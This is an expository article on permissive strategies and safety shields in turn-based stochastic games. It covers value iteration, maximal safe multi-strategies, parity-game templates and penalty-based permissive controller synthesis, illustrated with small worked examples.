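# Permissive strategies and safety shields derived from stochastic games

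## Games against an environment, and why one best strategy is not enough

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of a controller in an environment that is partly random and partly hostile. The controller might be a delivery drone's software, with the wind as the random part and another aircraft with an unpredictable pilot as the hostile part. Engineers solve such games to find a strategy, which is a rule for the controller that keeps the probability of an accident low however the hostile part behaves. The usual result is a single strategy with one action for each situation. A permissive strategy instead gives a set of acceptable actions, and a safety shield is a program that restricts a learning agent to such a set. Both start from the computation that produces the single strategy.

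### The model

These games are turn-based, meaning that exactly one side chooses in each state. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) defines a turn-based stochastic game as having a finite set of states divided between the controller and the environment, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function δ. The owner of the current state *s* picks an available action *a*, and the game moves to *s′* with probability δ(*s*, *a*)(*s′*). The owner of *s′* chooses next, and play continues this way forever.

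Chance and the opponent model different kinds of uncertainty. *PRISM-games* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017), which describes a tool for solving these games, uses probabilities for noise, failures and delays, and opposing players for uncooperative agents and events that nobody controls. The modeller has to know the probability of each random event but only the possible moves of an opponent, and the analysis assumes the opponent makes the worst one.

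Without the opponent, a stochastic game becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the controller makes all the choices and everything else is random. MDPs are the standard model in reinforcement learning. They are also easier to solve. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that the basic problem can be solved in polynomial time for MDPs, whereas for games it is in the complexity class NP ∩ coNP.

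A strategy maps the history of the play so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. It is memoryless if the distribution depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action. A learning agent's strategy is usually called a policy.

Now fix a strategy σ for the controller and a strategy π for the opponent. No choices remain, only chance, so each state *s* has a definite probability *P*(*s*, σ, π) of ever reaching an unsafe state. The value that matters for safety is this probability under the best controller and the worst opponent:

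V(*s*) = min over σ of max over π of *P*(*s*, σ, π)

Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, recall that the value is the same whichever side commits first, so the order of "min" and "max" does not matter, even though the opponent here sees σ before replying. They also recall that memoryless deterministic strategies are enough for both sides, which is why the standard solution consists of just one action per controller state.

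Value iteration computes V by repeated local updates. It starts with an estimate of 1 at unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. In each round, for each action in a state, it averages the old estimates of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The new estimate is the smallest of these averages if the controller owns the state, and the largest if the opponent does. After *i* rounds, the estimate equals the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *i* steps when both sides play their best, so the estimates never fall, and they converge to V. Because they approach V from below, a program that stops early underestimates the danger. Křetínský and colleagues report that until recently even the most widely used model checkers (programs that verify such models) could return arbitrarily wrong results, because they had no bound on the error. Adding a second sequence of estimates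 that starts too high and comes down provides this bound. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop once the gap is small. Making the upper sequence come down takes extra work, because states on a cycle can keep each other's estimates too high forever.

Once V is known, finding the strategy takes little extra work. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the rule for MDPs in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*. A strategy minimises the probability of reaching a given state by choosing, in each state, the action with the lowest average value. The same rule works for the controller in a turn-based game.

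### The crossing game

The following small game, which later sections reuse, shows what this procedure leaves out. A vehicle waits at state *h*. It can take a detour, which leads safely to the goal and ends the game. Or it can cut across a junction, which earns a reward of 1 but gives another driver the next move, at state *e*. If the vehicle survives, it returns to *h* and can choose again.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Reward | What happens next |
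| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *h* | controller | detour | 0 | goal |
| *h* | controller | cut | 1 | *e* |
| *e* | opponent | yield | 0 | crash with probability 0.01, otherwise *h* |
| *e* | opponent | push | 0 | crash with probability 0.05, otherwise *h* |

The goal and the crash are final, and the crash is the only unsafe state.

Value iteration begins with the estimate 1 at the crash and 0 at *h*, *e* and the goal. In the first round *h* keeps the estimate 0, since both of its actions lead to states with estimate 0. At *e* the opponent compares 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 for "yield" with 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05 for "push", and takes the larger. In the second round *h* gets the smaller of 0 (detour) and 0.05 (cut), which is 0, and *e* stays at 0.05. After that nothing changes. An upper sequence that starts from 1 at both *h* and *e*, and from 0 at the goal, arrives at the same numbers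 after two rounds, so there is no error left to worry about:

V(*h*) = 0 and V(*e*) = 0.05

The optimal strategy is therefore "always detour". It never crashes, and it never earns anything either.

This strategy shows only that "detour" is safer than "cut". "Always detour" would still be optimal if "push" caused a crash with probability 1 instead of 0.05, or if "yield" and "push" each caused a crash only once in a million times. Someone who has only the strategy cannot tell these three games apart, although in one of them cutting is close to harmless and in another it is certain to cause a crash when met with "push".

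The difference matters to anybody who would accept a small risk in return for the reward. A controller that cuts once and then takes the detour earns 1 and crashes with probability at most 0.05. If it cuts twice before the detour, the bound is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If it never stops cutting, it will eventually crash with probability 1, even against a driver who always yields, because each cut still carries a risk of 0.01. Whether cutting is acceptable therefore depends on how much risk is tolerable and how often the controller cuts. Solving the game gives the number needed to start answering this question, V(*e*) = 0.05, but that number is lost if only the best action is kept.

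### What a learning agent does, and why it needs room

In reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action, then receives an observation of the new state and a reward. Over many episodes, it learns a policy that maximizes its average reward. At first it does not know what its actions do, so it has to divide its time between exploration (trying actions to see what happens) and exploitation (using the actions that have worked best so far). Exploration is the obvious source of accidents, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) add in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent penalized for unsafe actions during training may still choose one after it has stopped exploring.

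In the crossing game, a learning agent has to try cutting to discover that it brings rewards. If the agent is forced to follow the optimal strategy, every episode ends after one move with a reward of 0, and there is nothing to learn. If its choices are unrestricted, it collects on average 20 rewards before its first crash against a driver who always pushes, or 100 against one who always yields. It may well learn to rate cutting highly before it ever crashes.

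Könighofer and colleagues show the same tension in a simulated drone that delivers a package between buildings in the wind. The agent that had to avoid all risk learned to fly the long way round. Agents that could take a small risk learned faster than it did and ended with a higher reward than both it and an unrestricted agent. This is one small grid world, built by researchers who develop shields, so it shows that banning all risk can lower the reward, but not by how much it usually does. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that restrictions can slow learning, because an agent may need to see some unsafe states to understand its task.

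### Three uses for more than one action

Interest in controllers that leave options open predates this line of work on learning. In *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024) trace it to Ramadge and Wonham, who in 1987 called one controller more permissive than another if it allows everything the other allows. Dräger and colleagues applied the idea to stochastic games by using multi-strategies, which allow several actions per state and incur a penalty for each action they forbid.

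One use of permissive strategies is to let an agent optimise a goal that was unknown when the game was solved. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, give the example of a self-driving car. Engineers can state in advance that the car must always keep to the correct lane, never jump a red light and eventually arrive, but the car has to learn the preferences of the person who works with it. Their method first extracts a permissive strategy from a two-player game without chance, then runs a learning algorithm that can choose only among the actions this strategy allows. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward against the least favourable environment. Every allowed action is compatible with the requirements, so not knowing the reward cannot lead the agent to break them.

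Whether the agent also finds the best policy depends on the requirements, which Wen and colleagues write in a formal language called temporal logic. They prove that the agent does find it when the requirements belong to a certain fragment of that logic. Outside that fragment, the requirements still hold, but the agent may earn less reward than it could have. In their two-state example, the system earns 10 for every step it stays where it is, but it must eventually leave. Leaving one step later always earns more, so no strategy with finite memory is the best.

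A set of actions also helps when an action becomes unavailable at run time, because a motor fails or a road closes. A controller with a single strategy then has no instruction for the affected state until someone solves the changed game. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) avoids this with strategy templates, which describe many winning strategies compactly through conditions on individual moves. In the paper's example, the controller must keep returning to state *c* or state *d* forever, and its current strategy alternates between state *a* and *d*. The template requires only that a play that keeps returning to *a* also keeps taking one of the two moves from *a* to *c* or *d*. When the move from *a* to *d* becomes unavailable, the controller can therefore switch to the move from *a* to *c* without solving the game again.

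The crossing game shows when this fails. If the detour closes, "cut" is the only action left at *h*. Cutting for a single round carries a crash probability of at most 0.05, provided the detour then reopens. If the detour never reopens, the vehicle keeps cutting until it crashes. The value of a list of alternatives therefore depends on what is guaranteed for the actions that remain after one is lost.

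Requirements can change as well as actions. Dräger and colleagues mention constraints that arrive at run time and make some actions preferable to others. Anand and colleagues add a new requirement without starting over. They solve the game for that requirement alone and combine its template with the existing one, so that the controller keeps only strategies that satisfy both. On 1,400 benchmark games, their tool was faster than an established solver in more than 90% of cases when all requirements were known from the start. When requirements arrived one at a time, its lead grew with the number of requirements, as one would expect if the other solver has to start again each time.

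However, two templates that each leave the controller a way to win can conflict when combined, leaving it no usable move in some state. The tool then has to recompute, and in principle it can miss a solution that exists. It never missed one in the 1,400 test games, and Anand and colleagues conclude that such conflicts are rare in practice, at least for games of the kind they tested.

Those games contain no chance. Phalakarn and colleagues extend the templates to stochastic games, but accept only strategies that meet the requirement with probability 1. This rules out "cut", because after a single cut either of the opponent's moves can end in a crash. A user who would accept a crash probability of 0.05 is again left with only "always detour".

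## The largest set of safe actions, and when it exists

Suppose a controller must never enter an unsafe state, whatever the opponent does and however chance turns out. Then a single multi-strategy allows every action a safe controller could ever use, and a short algorithm finds it. Requirements such as eventually reaching a goal usually have no such multi-strategy. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) turned a large class of these requirements into safety problems, so the safety case comes first.

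### Computing the safe set

The algorithm keeps a set *W* of states, which at first contains every state that is not itself unsafe. It then applies two rules until neither removes anything more:

- Remove a controller state if every action there has a possible next state outside *W*.
- Remove an opponent state if at least one action there has a possible next state outside *W*.

In each remaining controller state, the finished multi-strategy allows every action whose possible next states (those with probability above 0) all lie in *W*. At least one such action exists, because otherwise the algorithm would have removed the state. Anand and colleagues note that the computation takes time proportional to the number of edges in the graph.

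Bernet and colleagues give this algorithm for games without chance. Phalakarn and colleagues use the same computation for stochastic games, treating random outcomes as if the opponent picked them. This gives the exact answer for safety, because a play that becomes unsafe does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible outcomes has a probability above 0. So if the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 0, no unsafe state can be reached, and *W* is the set of states where V(*s*) = 0.

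Adding a third option at *h*, "wait", gives the vehicle in the crossing game more than one safe action. Waiting leaves it at *h* and earns nothing. The algorithm first removes the crash, and then removes *e* because the other driver has a move there that can end in a crash. At *h*, "cut" now leads outside *W*, but "detour" and "wait" do not, so *h* stays. The result is *W* = {*h*, goal}, with "detour" and "wait" allowed at *h* and "cut" forbidden.

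This result depends only on the transition graph, not on the probabilities 0.01 and 0.05. An engineer can therefore compute the largest safe multi-strategy without estimating any probabilities, but the result can be unsafe if the graph is missing a transition.

### Why it is the largest

The multi-strategy is sound. The allowed actions at a controller state in *W* lead only to states in *W*. So do all actions at an opponent state in *W*, because the algorithm would otherwise have removed that state. A play that starts in *W* therefore stays there, and *W* contains no unsafe state. This holds for every compliant strategy, including strategies that randomise or use memory.

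No sound multi-strategy allows more, which follows by induction on the order in which the algorithm removed states. From every removed state, the opponent can force a positive probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the controller does. This is obvious for the unsafe states. For states removed later, every action may lead to an earlier removed state if the controller chooses, and at least one action may do so if the opponent chooses. In both cases, play may reach an earlier removed state and, from there, an unsafe one. A safe controller therefore cannot use an action that may leave *W* after any history.

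Another argument for why a largest sound multi-strategy exists also explains what goes wrong for other goals. Two sound multi-strategies, each defined on a set of safe states that its allowed actions never leave, can be merged by allowing in each state every action that either of them allows there. Each allowed action still leads into one of the two sets, so the play stays in their union, which contains only safe states, and the merged multi-strategy is sound. A finite game has finitely many ways to assign a set of actions to each state, so merging all the sound multi-strategies produces one that contains all the others. It is unique, since two multi-strategies with this property would contain each other and so be equal.

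### Why goals are different

Now suppose the vehicle must also reach the goal. It can take the detour at once, or wait once or a hundred times before taking it. If we merge all these strategies, both "wait" and "detour" are allowed at every moment, so a vehicle that waits forever is compliant and stays safe but never reaches the goal.

A sound multi-strategy for this goal must therefore forbid waiting at some point. For each one, another sound multi-strategy forbids waiting one step later and allows more, so there is no largest one. Merging works for safety because every violation shows up after finitely many steps. With this goal, no finite amount of waiting is a violation, so each multi-strategy in the collection is sound. Their limit is unsound because it allows waiting forever.

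Bernet and colleagues prove that a game without chance has a largest winning multi-strategy only if it is equivalent to a safety game. Let *W* now be the set of states from which the controller can win, and suppose that some infinite play stays inside *W* but loses. For any number *n*, the controller can follow this play for *n* steps, as long as the opponent follows it too, and then switch to a winning strategy, because it is still in *W*. A multi-strategy that covered all these strategies would allow every finite beginning of the losing play, and therefore the losing play itself. So a largest winning multi-strategy exists only if every play inside *W* wins, and then the controller only has to stay inside *W*, which is a safety requirement.

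For other goals, one has to settle for a permissive strategy that is not the largest. One option, described in the next section, is to assign a penalty to each forbidden action and minimise the total. Bernet and colleagues instead ask for a multi-strategy that covers a specific, useful class of strategies.

### Permissive strategies for parity games

Their result concerns parity objectives. The modeller gives each state a whole-number priority, and the controller wins an infinite play if the smallest priority that appears infinitely often is even. (Anand and colleagues use the largest instead, which is only a difference of convention.) In the crossing game, "reach the goal" becomes a parity objective if the goal has priority 0 and every other state has priority 1. A vehicle that arrives stays at the goal forever, so the smallest recurring priority is 0 and the controller wins. If the vehicle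 waits forever, the only recurring priority is 1 and the controller loses.

Parity objectives can express every condition on infinite plays that a finite automaton can check. In parity games without chance, a controller that can win can do so with a memoryless strategy. Bernet and colleagues call a winning strategy permissive if it allows every play that any memoryless winning strategy allows, including memoryless strategies that permit several moves in a state.

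A permissive strategy in this sense may need memory, as a small game from their paper shows. The controller owns all three states, *p*, *q* and *r*, and must visit *r* only finitely often. From *p* it can move to *q* or *r*, from *r* only to *q*, and from *q* it can return to *p* or stay. A memoryless controller can win by ruling out either the move from *p* to *r* or the move from *q* to *p*. If it always permits both moves, the play can visit *r* infinitely often. To allow the behaviour of both winning strategies, the controller has to keep track of visits to *r*.

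In general, Bernet and colleagues do this with one counter for each odd priority:

1. When the play visits a state with odd priority *k*, the counter for *k* goes up by one.
2. When the play visits a state with a smaller priority than *k*, the counter for *k* returns to 0.
3. The limit of the counter for *k* is the number of states with priority *k*. If the counter is already full, the next visit carries over to the counter for the next smaller odd priority, as in an odometer. When there is nothing left to carry to, the counters overflow.

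The controller must now avoid an overflow forever. This is a safety requirement, so the algorithm from the start of this section finds the largest multi-strategy for it.

Any play without an overflow wins the original game. If it lost, its smallest recurring priority would be odd. From some point on, no smaller priority would reset the counter for that priority, which would rise until it overflowed. A memoryless winning strategy never causes an overflow. Between two resets, it cannot visit the same state of odd priority *k* twice, because the loop could then repeat forever and the play would lose. The number of visits to states with priority *k* between resets is therefore at most the number of such states. The largest multi-strategy that avoids overflow thus covers every memoryless winning strategy.

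In the crossing game, if chance counts as part of the opponent, the three states with priority 1 are *h*, *e* and the crash. With a limit of 3, the strategy lets the vehicle wait twice before it must take the detour. A limit of 100 would let it wait 99 times. Both strategies are permissive by the definition, since both allow the game's only memoryless winning strategy, "always detour". The definition therefore guarantees very little here, and the two waits come from a limit that isn't based on how long anyone wants the vehicle to wait.

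The expanded game contains a copy of each state for every setting of the counters, which makes it exponentially larger than the original. Bernet and colleagues avoid storing it by keeping only the highest winning setting for each state. This is enough because if the controller can win from a state with one setting, it can also win with any lower one. With *n* states and *d* priorities, their algorithm runs in time proportional to *n* to the power *d*/2 + 1. In 2002 this matched the best known bound for deciding who wins, so computing the permissive strategy as well did not increase the worst-case bound.

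*Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2012) extends the idea to Muller games, in which the winner depends on exactly which set of states recurs forever. Winning such a game can require memory, so it no longer makes sense to aim to cover the memoryless strategies. Instead, the paper assigns a score to each set of states that would make the opponent win. The score counts how many times the play has visited every state in the set since it last left the set. A controller that can win can also keep all these scores at 2 or below. The paper's permissive strategy covers every multi-strategy that does so, and is derived from a safety game with at most (*n*!)³ states, where *n* is the number of states in the original game. For ten states this bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹, although a particular game may need far fewer.

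Neider and colleagues also note that the same method applies to many other goals. In a game where the controller has to answer requests, for example, it yields the most general strategy that answers every request within a fixed number of steps. With a deadline, any violation of "eventually" can be detected after finitely many steps, so a largest multi-strategy exists again. But the user has to choose the deadline, and a multi-strategy computed for one deadline rules out strategies that would meet only a later one.

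### Strategy templates

Strategy templates need no deadline. Where a multi-strategy lists the allowed actions, a template places conditions on edges, which are moves from one state to the next, and these conditions can concern the whole infinite play. Anand and colleagues use three of them for games without chance:

| Condition | What the controller must do |
| --- | --- |
| unsafe edge | never take it |
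| co-live edge | take it only finitely many times |
| live-group (a set of edges) | if the play visits the start of any of these edges infinitely often, take edges from the group infinitely often |

In the crossing game with waiting, "cut" is an unsafe edge. If "wait" is a co-live edge, the template covers every strategy that never cuts and is certain to stop waiting eventually. This includes strategies with any cut-off on waiting, which no single multi-strategy can combine.

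Making "detour" a live-group on its own would be equally correct. A vehicle that stayed at *h* forever would then have to take the detour infinitely often, which is impossible because the first detour ends the game. Both templates therefore allow the same plays. The algorithm by Anand and colleagues produces the live-group version, and the algorithm by Phalakarn and colleagues for reaching a goal produces the version with the co-live edge.

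However, checking one action at a time cannot enforce such a template, because no individual "wait" breaks the rule that the vehicle may wait only finitely often. A controller therefore needs a procedure that turns the template into a strategy, and the choice of procedure affects how much freedom the controller keeps. Anand and colleagues delete all unsafe and co-live edges and alternate between the remaining ones, so the vehicle waits at most once with the live-group version and never with the co-live version.

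Phalakarn and colleagues keep the co-live edges but use them less and less. Each edge starts with a weight of 1, and the controller picks an edge with probability proportional to its weight. Taking a co-live edge multiplies its weight by a number α below 1. The controller can also raise the weight of edges in live-groups to make the play progress more often. With α = 1/2, the vehicle waits with probability 1/2 at first, then 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9, so the probability of four waits in a row is 1/270. Any finite number of waits remains possible, but waiting forever has probability 0. A fair coin at each step would also end the waiting in this game, but the shrinking weights matter when a play returns to the same state forever and has to stop using one of its edges.

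### Computing templates and what they leave out

Computing a template takes no longer than computing a single strategy, at least in the worst case. For the goal of visiting some set of states *I* infinitely often, the algorithm first finds the states from which the controller can win, then works backwards from *I*. It adds every state from which the play must reach *I* whatever the players do. Next it finds the controller states with a move into this enlarged set, records those moves as a live-group, and adds these states too. It repeats both steps until it has added every winning state. A controller that keeps using moves from each group keeps returning to *I*, because those moves lead to states that were added earlier.

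Templates for safety goals are as permissive as possible, because they forbid only the edges that leave *W*. Templates for recurring goals can exclude winning strategies. In an example by Anand and colleagues, the controller must keep returning to state *d*. From state *a* it can move directly to *d*, or to state *b*, where the opponent chooses whether to go to *d* or back to *a*. The controller can win by moving to *b* first and going directly to *d* only if the opponent has just sent it back to *a*. The template excludes this strategy because the template's live-group contains only the move from *a* to *d*, which the controller never uses against an opponent who always continues to *d*.

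Excluding strategies in this way can also make the tool miss a winning strategy when it combines the template for a new requirement with an existing one. Suppose the controller may visit *b* only finitely often, and a new requirement allows it either to visit *b* infinitely often or to stay at *a* forever. Staying at *a* satisfies both requirements, but the template for the new one requires returning to *b*, which conflicts with the existing template. The tool cannot steer the play away from the conflicting states, so it reports that the controller cannot win from any state, although the controller can win from every state.

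This failure never occurred in the benchmark tests by Anand and colleagues, but their tool, PeSTel, was not always faster on average than the established solver, GenZiel. When requirements arrived one at a time, PeSTel averaged 91 milliseconds and GenZiel 208. When all requirements were known in advance, PeSTel was faster on most games but averaged 60 milliseconds, against 47 for GenZiel. On a separate set of 200 games, PeSTel averaged 343 milliseconds and GenZiel 64. PeSTel's slow cases were games that the controller could not win from any state. GenZiel detects this quickly, whereas PeSTel does so only after solving the game for most of the requirements separately.

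Anand and colleagues also disabled randomly chosen edges in more than 200 games and checked whether the template still left the controller a usable move in every state. In most games it did, even with 30% of the edges disabled, and the conflicts that arose affected only a few states. Random edge failures may be easier to handle than real faults, since a broken motor would disable many related moves at once.

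A simple check for edges that fail temporarily is whether every controller state has at least one edge that cannot fail and is neither unsafe nor co-live. If so, the controller can still win as long as each faulty edge keeps becoming available when the play is at the state where that edge begins. In the crossing game, the live-group version of the template lets the vehicle wait at *h* when the detour closes, until it reopens. The co-live version allows the same plays but fails the check because "wait" is then a co-live edge.

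### Templates when chance plays a part

The algorithm could treat chance as an opponent for safety without losing anything, but it cannot do so for goals. Suppose that, on each attempt, snow blocks the detour with probability 0.1 and sends the vehicle back to *h*. An opponent could block the detour every time, so a method that treats chance as an opponent would report that the vehicle might never arrive. But the probability of being blocked *n* times in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches 0 as *n* grows, so a vehicle that keeps trying reaches the goal with probability 1.

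Phalakarn and colleagues call a strategy almost-sure winning if it succeeds with probability 1 against every opponent. Their computation counts a random move as progress if all its outcomes stay within the winning states and at least one leads closer to the goal. The exact probabilities again make no difference. For parity objectives, they replace each random state with a small arrangement of states controlled by the two players. They then compute a template for the resulting game, which has no random states, and discard the conditions on the added edges. In the first version of the paper, from September 2024, they prove these constructions correct but report no experiments, so the evidence that conflicts are rare comes from games without chance.

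*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) covers games in which both sides choose at the same time instead of taking turns. In its example, a robot has to enter a region alone while another robot tries to enter with it. The other robot can block any predictable choice, so the template requires the first robot to give both of its moves a positive probability.

*Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024), the revised version of the stochastic templates, also covers positive winning, which requires only that the controller succeed with a probability above 0. In the crossing game, this allows a vehicle to cut once and then take the detour. But positive winning would also allow that plan if a push caused a crash 95% of the time, because the vehicle would still have a 5% chance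 of arriving.

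## Measuring permissiveness when some risk is allowed

When a controller must never reach an unsafe state, one sound multi-strategy contains all the others. If the requirement allows some risk, such as a crash probability of at most 0.05, such a multi-strategy may not exist. The bound limits the total crash probability, so whether an action is acceptable in one state depends on what the multi-strategy allows in other states.

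### The coin game

A game without an opponent is enough to show this. A vehicle moves to state *L* or state *R*, each with probability 0.5. In either state, the controller can choose "careful", which never causes a crash, or "risky", which causes one with probability 0.1. Then the game ends. The total crash probability must not exceed 0.05.

| Allowed at *L* | Allowed at *R* | Highest crash probability |
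| --- | --- | --- |
| careful | careful | 0 |
| careful, risky | careful | 0.05 |
| careful | careful, risky | 0.05 |
| careful, risky | careful, risky | 0.1 |

A sound multi-strategy can allow "risky" at *L* or at *R*, but not at both. Under strict safety, merging two sound multi-strategies gave another sound one because no allowed action added any risk. Here each "risky" adds 0.05, so a merged multi-strategy that allows it at both *L* and *R* exceeds the risk limit.

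The controller's designer therefore needs a way to decide where the vehicle may take its risk. Threshold shields (covered in the next section) avoid this decision by comparing each action's own risk with a fixed number. Dräger and colleagues keep the limit on the total risk and look for the sound multi-strategy with the lowest penalty.

### Multi-strategies and penalties

Dräger, Forejt and colleagues presented this method, permissive controller synthesis, at a conference in 2014 and published the full proofs a year later. The user supplies a stochastic game, a requirement, and a penalty ψ(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0 for forbidding action *a* in controller state *s*. The requirement sets a limit on either the probability of reaching certain states or the expected total reward, where "reward" can also mean something to keep low, such as time or energy. The probability requirement is a special case of the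 reward requirement, because if every target state leads to a single final step with reward 1, the expected total reward equals the probability of reaching a target.

A deterministic multi-strategy assigns one non-empty set of allowed actions to each controller state. A randomised multi-strategy draws the set at random each time the play visits the state. Let θ(*s*)(*B*) be the probability that the multi-strategy θ draws the set *B* in state *s*. A strategy σ complies with θ if, for every state *s* and set *B*, there is a probability distribution *d*(*s*, *B*) over the actions in *B* such that

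σ(*s*)(*a*) = Σ θ(*s*)(*B*) · *d*(*s*, *B*)(*a*), summed over all sets *B* that contain *a*

The controller sees which set was drawn and chooses freely within it. In an illustration by Dräger and colleagues, half of the draws leave both east and south open, 30% allow only south, and 20% allow only east. The controller can therefore make its overall probability of going east anything from 0.2 to 0.7.

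As before, θ is sound if every compliant strategy meets the requirement against every opponent. To compare sound multi-strategies, Dräger and colleagues first define a local penalty for each controller state, which is the expected penalty for the actions that θ forbids there:

loc(θ, *s*) = Σ over *B* of θ(*s*)(*B*) · (sum of ψ(*s*, *a*) over the actions *a* not in *B*)

There are two ways to turn these into a total:

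- The static penalty is the sum of loc(θ, *s*) over all controller states, whether or not the play ever visits them.
- The dynamic penalty is the expected sum of loc(θ, *s*) over the controller states that the play visits, counting repeated visits, for whichever compliant strategy and opponent make it highest.

If forbidding "risky" carries a penalty of 1 at both *L* and *R* in the coin game, the lowest static penalty is 1 and the lowest dynamic penalty is 0.5, because the play reaches the restricted state only half the time. The two penalties can also rank multi-strategies differently. Suppose the coin lands on *L* with probability 0.8, and "risky" causes a crash with probability 0.05 at *L* and 0.2 at *R*. Allowing "risky" at either state adds 0.04 to the crash probability, which may not exceed 0.05, so the multi-strategy can still allow it at only one. The static penalty is 1 either way,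 but the dynamic penalty is 0.2 if the multi-strategy forbids "risky" at *R* and 0.8 if it forbids it at *L*. Minimising the dynamic penalty therefore keeps "risky" available at *L*, the state the vehicle is more likely to reach.

Dräger and colleagues stress that penalties serve to compare multi-strategies. A reward usually measures something in the system, but a penalty of 3 need not mean anything except that it is worse than a penalty of 2. The user has to decide how much each action matters, and different choices can produce different "most permissive" controllers.

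### The robot example

In an example by Dräger and colleagues, a robot moves between four locations, *s*₀, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₅, and has to reach *s*₅ in at most 5 moves on average. From *s*₀ it can go east to *s*₂ or south to *s*₃. From *s*₂ it can only go south, to *s*₅. From *s*₃ it can go east to *s*₅ or back north. A second robot can obstruct the moves east. If it does, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.25 from *s*₀ and 0.4 from *s*₃. If the attempt fails, the first robot stays where it is and chooses again.

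A move that succeeds with probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average. Going south and then east therefore takes 1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5 moves, and going east and then south takes 1/0.25 + 1 = 5. Ordinary synthesis returns only the faster route. With a limit of 5 expected moves, the most permissive deterministic multi-strategy allows both routes and forbids only "north" at *s*₃. Mixing the routes stays within the limit, because a robot that switches from east to south after a failed attempt needs fewer than 5 moves on average. Each forbidden action carries a penalty of 1, so the static penalty is 1. If the limit rises to 16 moves, the multi-strategy can also allow "north", and the penalty falls to 0.

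A randomised multi-strategy can allow "north" some of the time even under the limit of 5. At *s*₃ it draws {east} with probability 0.7 and {east, north} with probability 0.3, for a penalty of 0.7. (The published example has {north} in place of {east}, which looks like a misprint, since the robot could then always go north and the limit of 5 would not hold.)

### Allowing a risk about half the time

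Randomising makes a larger difference in the crossing game, where a vehicle chooses between a safe detour and a cut. If it cuts, another driver can cause a crash with probability 0.05. Suppose the total crash probability must not exceed 0.05 and forbidding "cut" carries a penalty of 1.

A deterministic multi-strategy that allows "cut" allows it every time the vehicle returns to *h*. A compliant vehicle could always cut, in which case it would eventually crash with probability 1. The best deterministic multi-strategy therefore forbids "cut", although a vehicle that cut once and then took the detour would stay within the limit. The multi-strategies considered here have no memory, so they cannot allow an action once and forbid it afterwards. Dräger and colleagues leave multi-strategies with memory to future work.

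Now let the multi-strategy allow both actions with probability *q* on each visit to *h*, and only the detour otherwise. The most dangerous compliant vehicle cuts whenever it can, and the most dangerous driver always pushes. If *V* is the crash probability from *h*, then

*V* = *q* · (0.05 + 0.95 *V*)

because the vehicle cuts with probability *q*, and then either crashes at once or returns to *h* and faces the same situation. Solving for *V* gives *V* = 0.05*q* / (1 − 0.95*q*). This is at most 0.05 when *q* ≤ 1 − 0.95*q*, so *q* can be as high as 1/1.95, or about 0.513. At this value the vehicle cuts once on average against a driver who always pushes, as often as the vehicle that cuts once and then takes the detour.

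The static penalty falls from 1 to 1 − 0.513 = 0.487. The dynamic penalty barely changes, because each cut brings the vehicle back to *h*, where the multi-strategy may forbid the next one. If the vehicle cuts whenever it can, the multi-strategy forbids "cut" exactly once before the game ends, unless the vehicle crashes first. Against a driver who always yields, the vehicle crashes with probability about 0.01, so the dynamic penalty is about 0.99, compared with 1 for forbidding "cut" outright.

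Whether randomised permission is sound also depends on what else the vehicle can do. If it could wait at *h* whenever the draw excluded "cut", it would get a new draw each time and could keep waiting until one allowed cutting. Then *V* = *q*(0.05 + 0.95*V*) + (1 − *q*)*V*, whose only solution for *q* above 0 is *V* = 1. A sound multi-strategy would have to forbid waiting whenever it forbade cutting. The definition of soundness covers this case only if the model includes the option to wait.

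### When randomising helps and when there is no optimum

Dräger and colleagues use an even smaller game to prove that randomised multi-strategies can be more permissive than deterministic ones. The game has a single choice between action *a*₁, which gives a reward of 1, and action *a*₂, which gives 0. The expected reward must be at least 0.5, and forbidding *a*₂ carries a penalty of 1. A deterministic multi-strategy must forbid *a*₂, because otherwise the controller could choose it and receive no reward, so its penalty is 1. A randomised multi-strategy that allows only *a*₁ or only *a*₂, with probability 0.5 each, meets the requirement with an expected penalty of 0.5. Ordinary synthesis never needs randomisation for requirements of this kind, but randomisation helps here because the reward must be balanced against the penalty.

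With static penalties, however, there may be no best randomised multi-strategy. Suppose the vehicle at *h* can only wait or take the detour, and it must reach the goal with probability 1. Forbidding "wait" has a penalty of 1. If the multi-strategy forbids waiting with a small probability ε on each visit, the vehicle can wait *n* times in a row with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as *n* grows. The multi-strategy is therefore sound, and its static penalty is ε. Reducing ε always lowers the penalty, but at ε = 0 the vehicle may wait forever. Dräger and colleagues use a game with the same structure in their proof.

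This example doesn't work for dynamic penalties. A vehicle that waits whenever it can visits *h* an average of 1/ε times and incurs a penalty of ε each time, so the dynamic penalty is 1 however small ε is. Dräger and colleagues leave open whether an optimum always exists for randomised multi-strategies with dynamic penalties. For deterministic multi-strategies, an optimum exists whenever there is a sound one, because a finite game has only finitely many of them.

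### How hard it is to find the best multi-strategy

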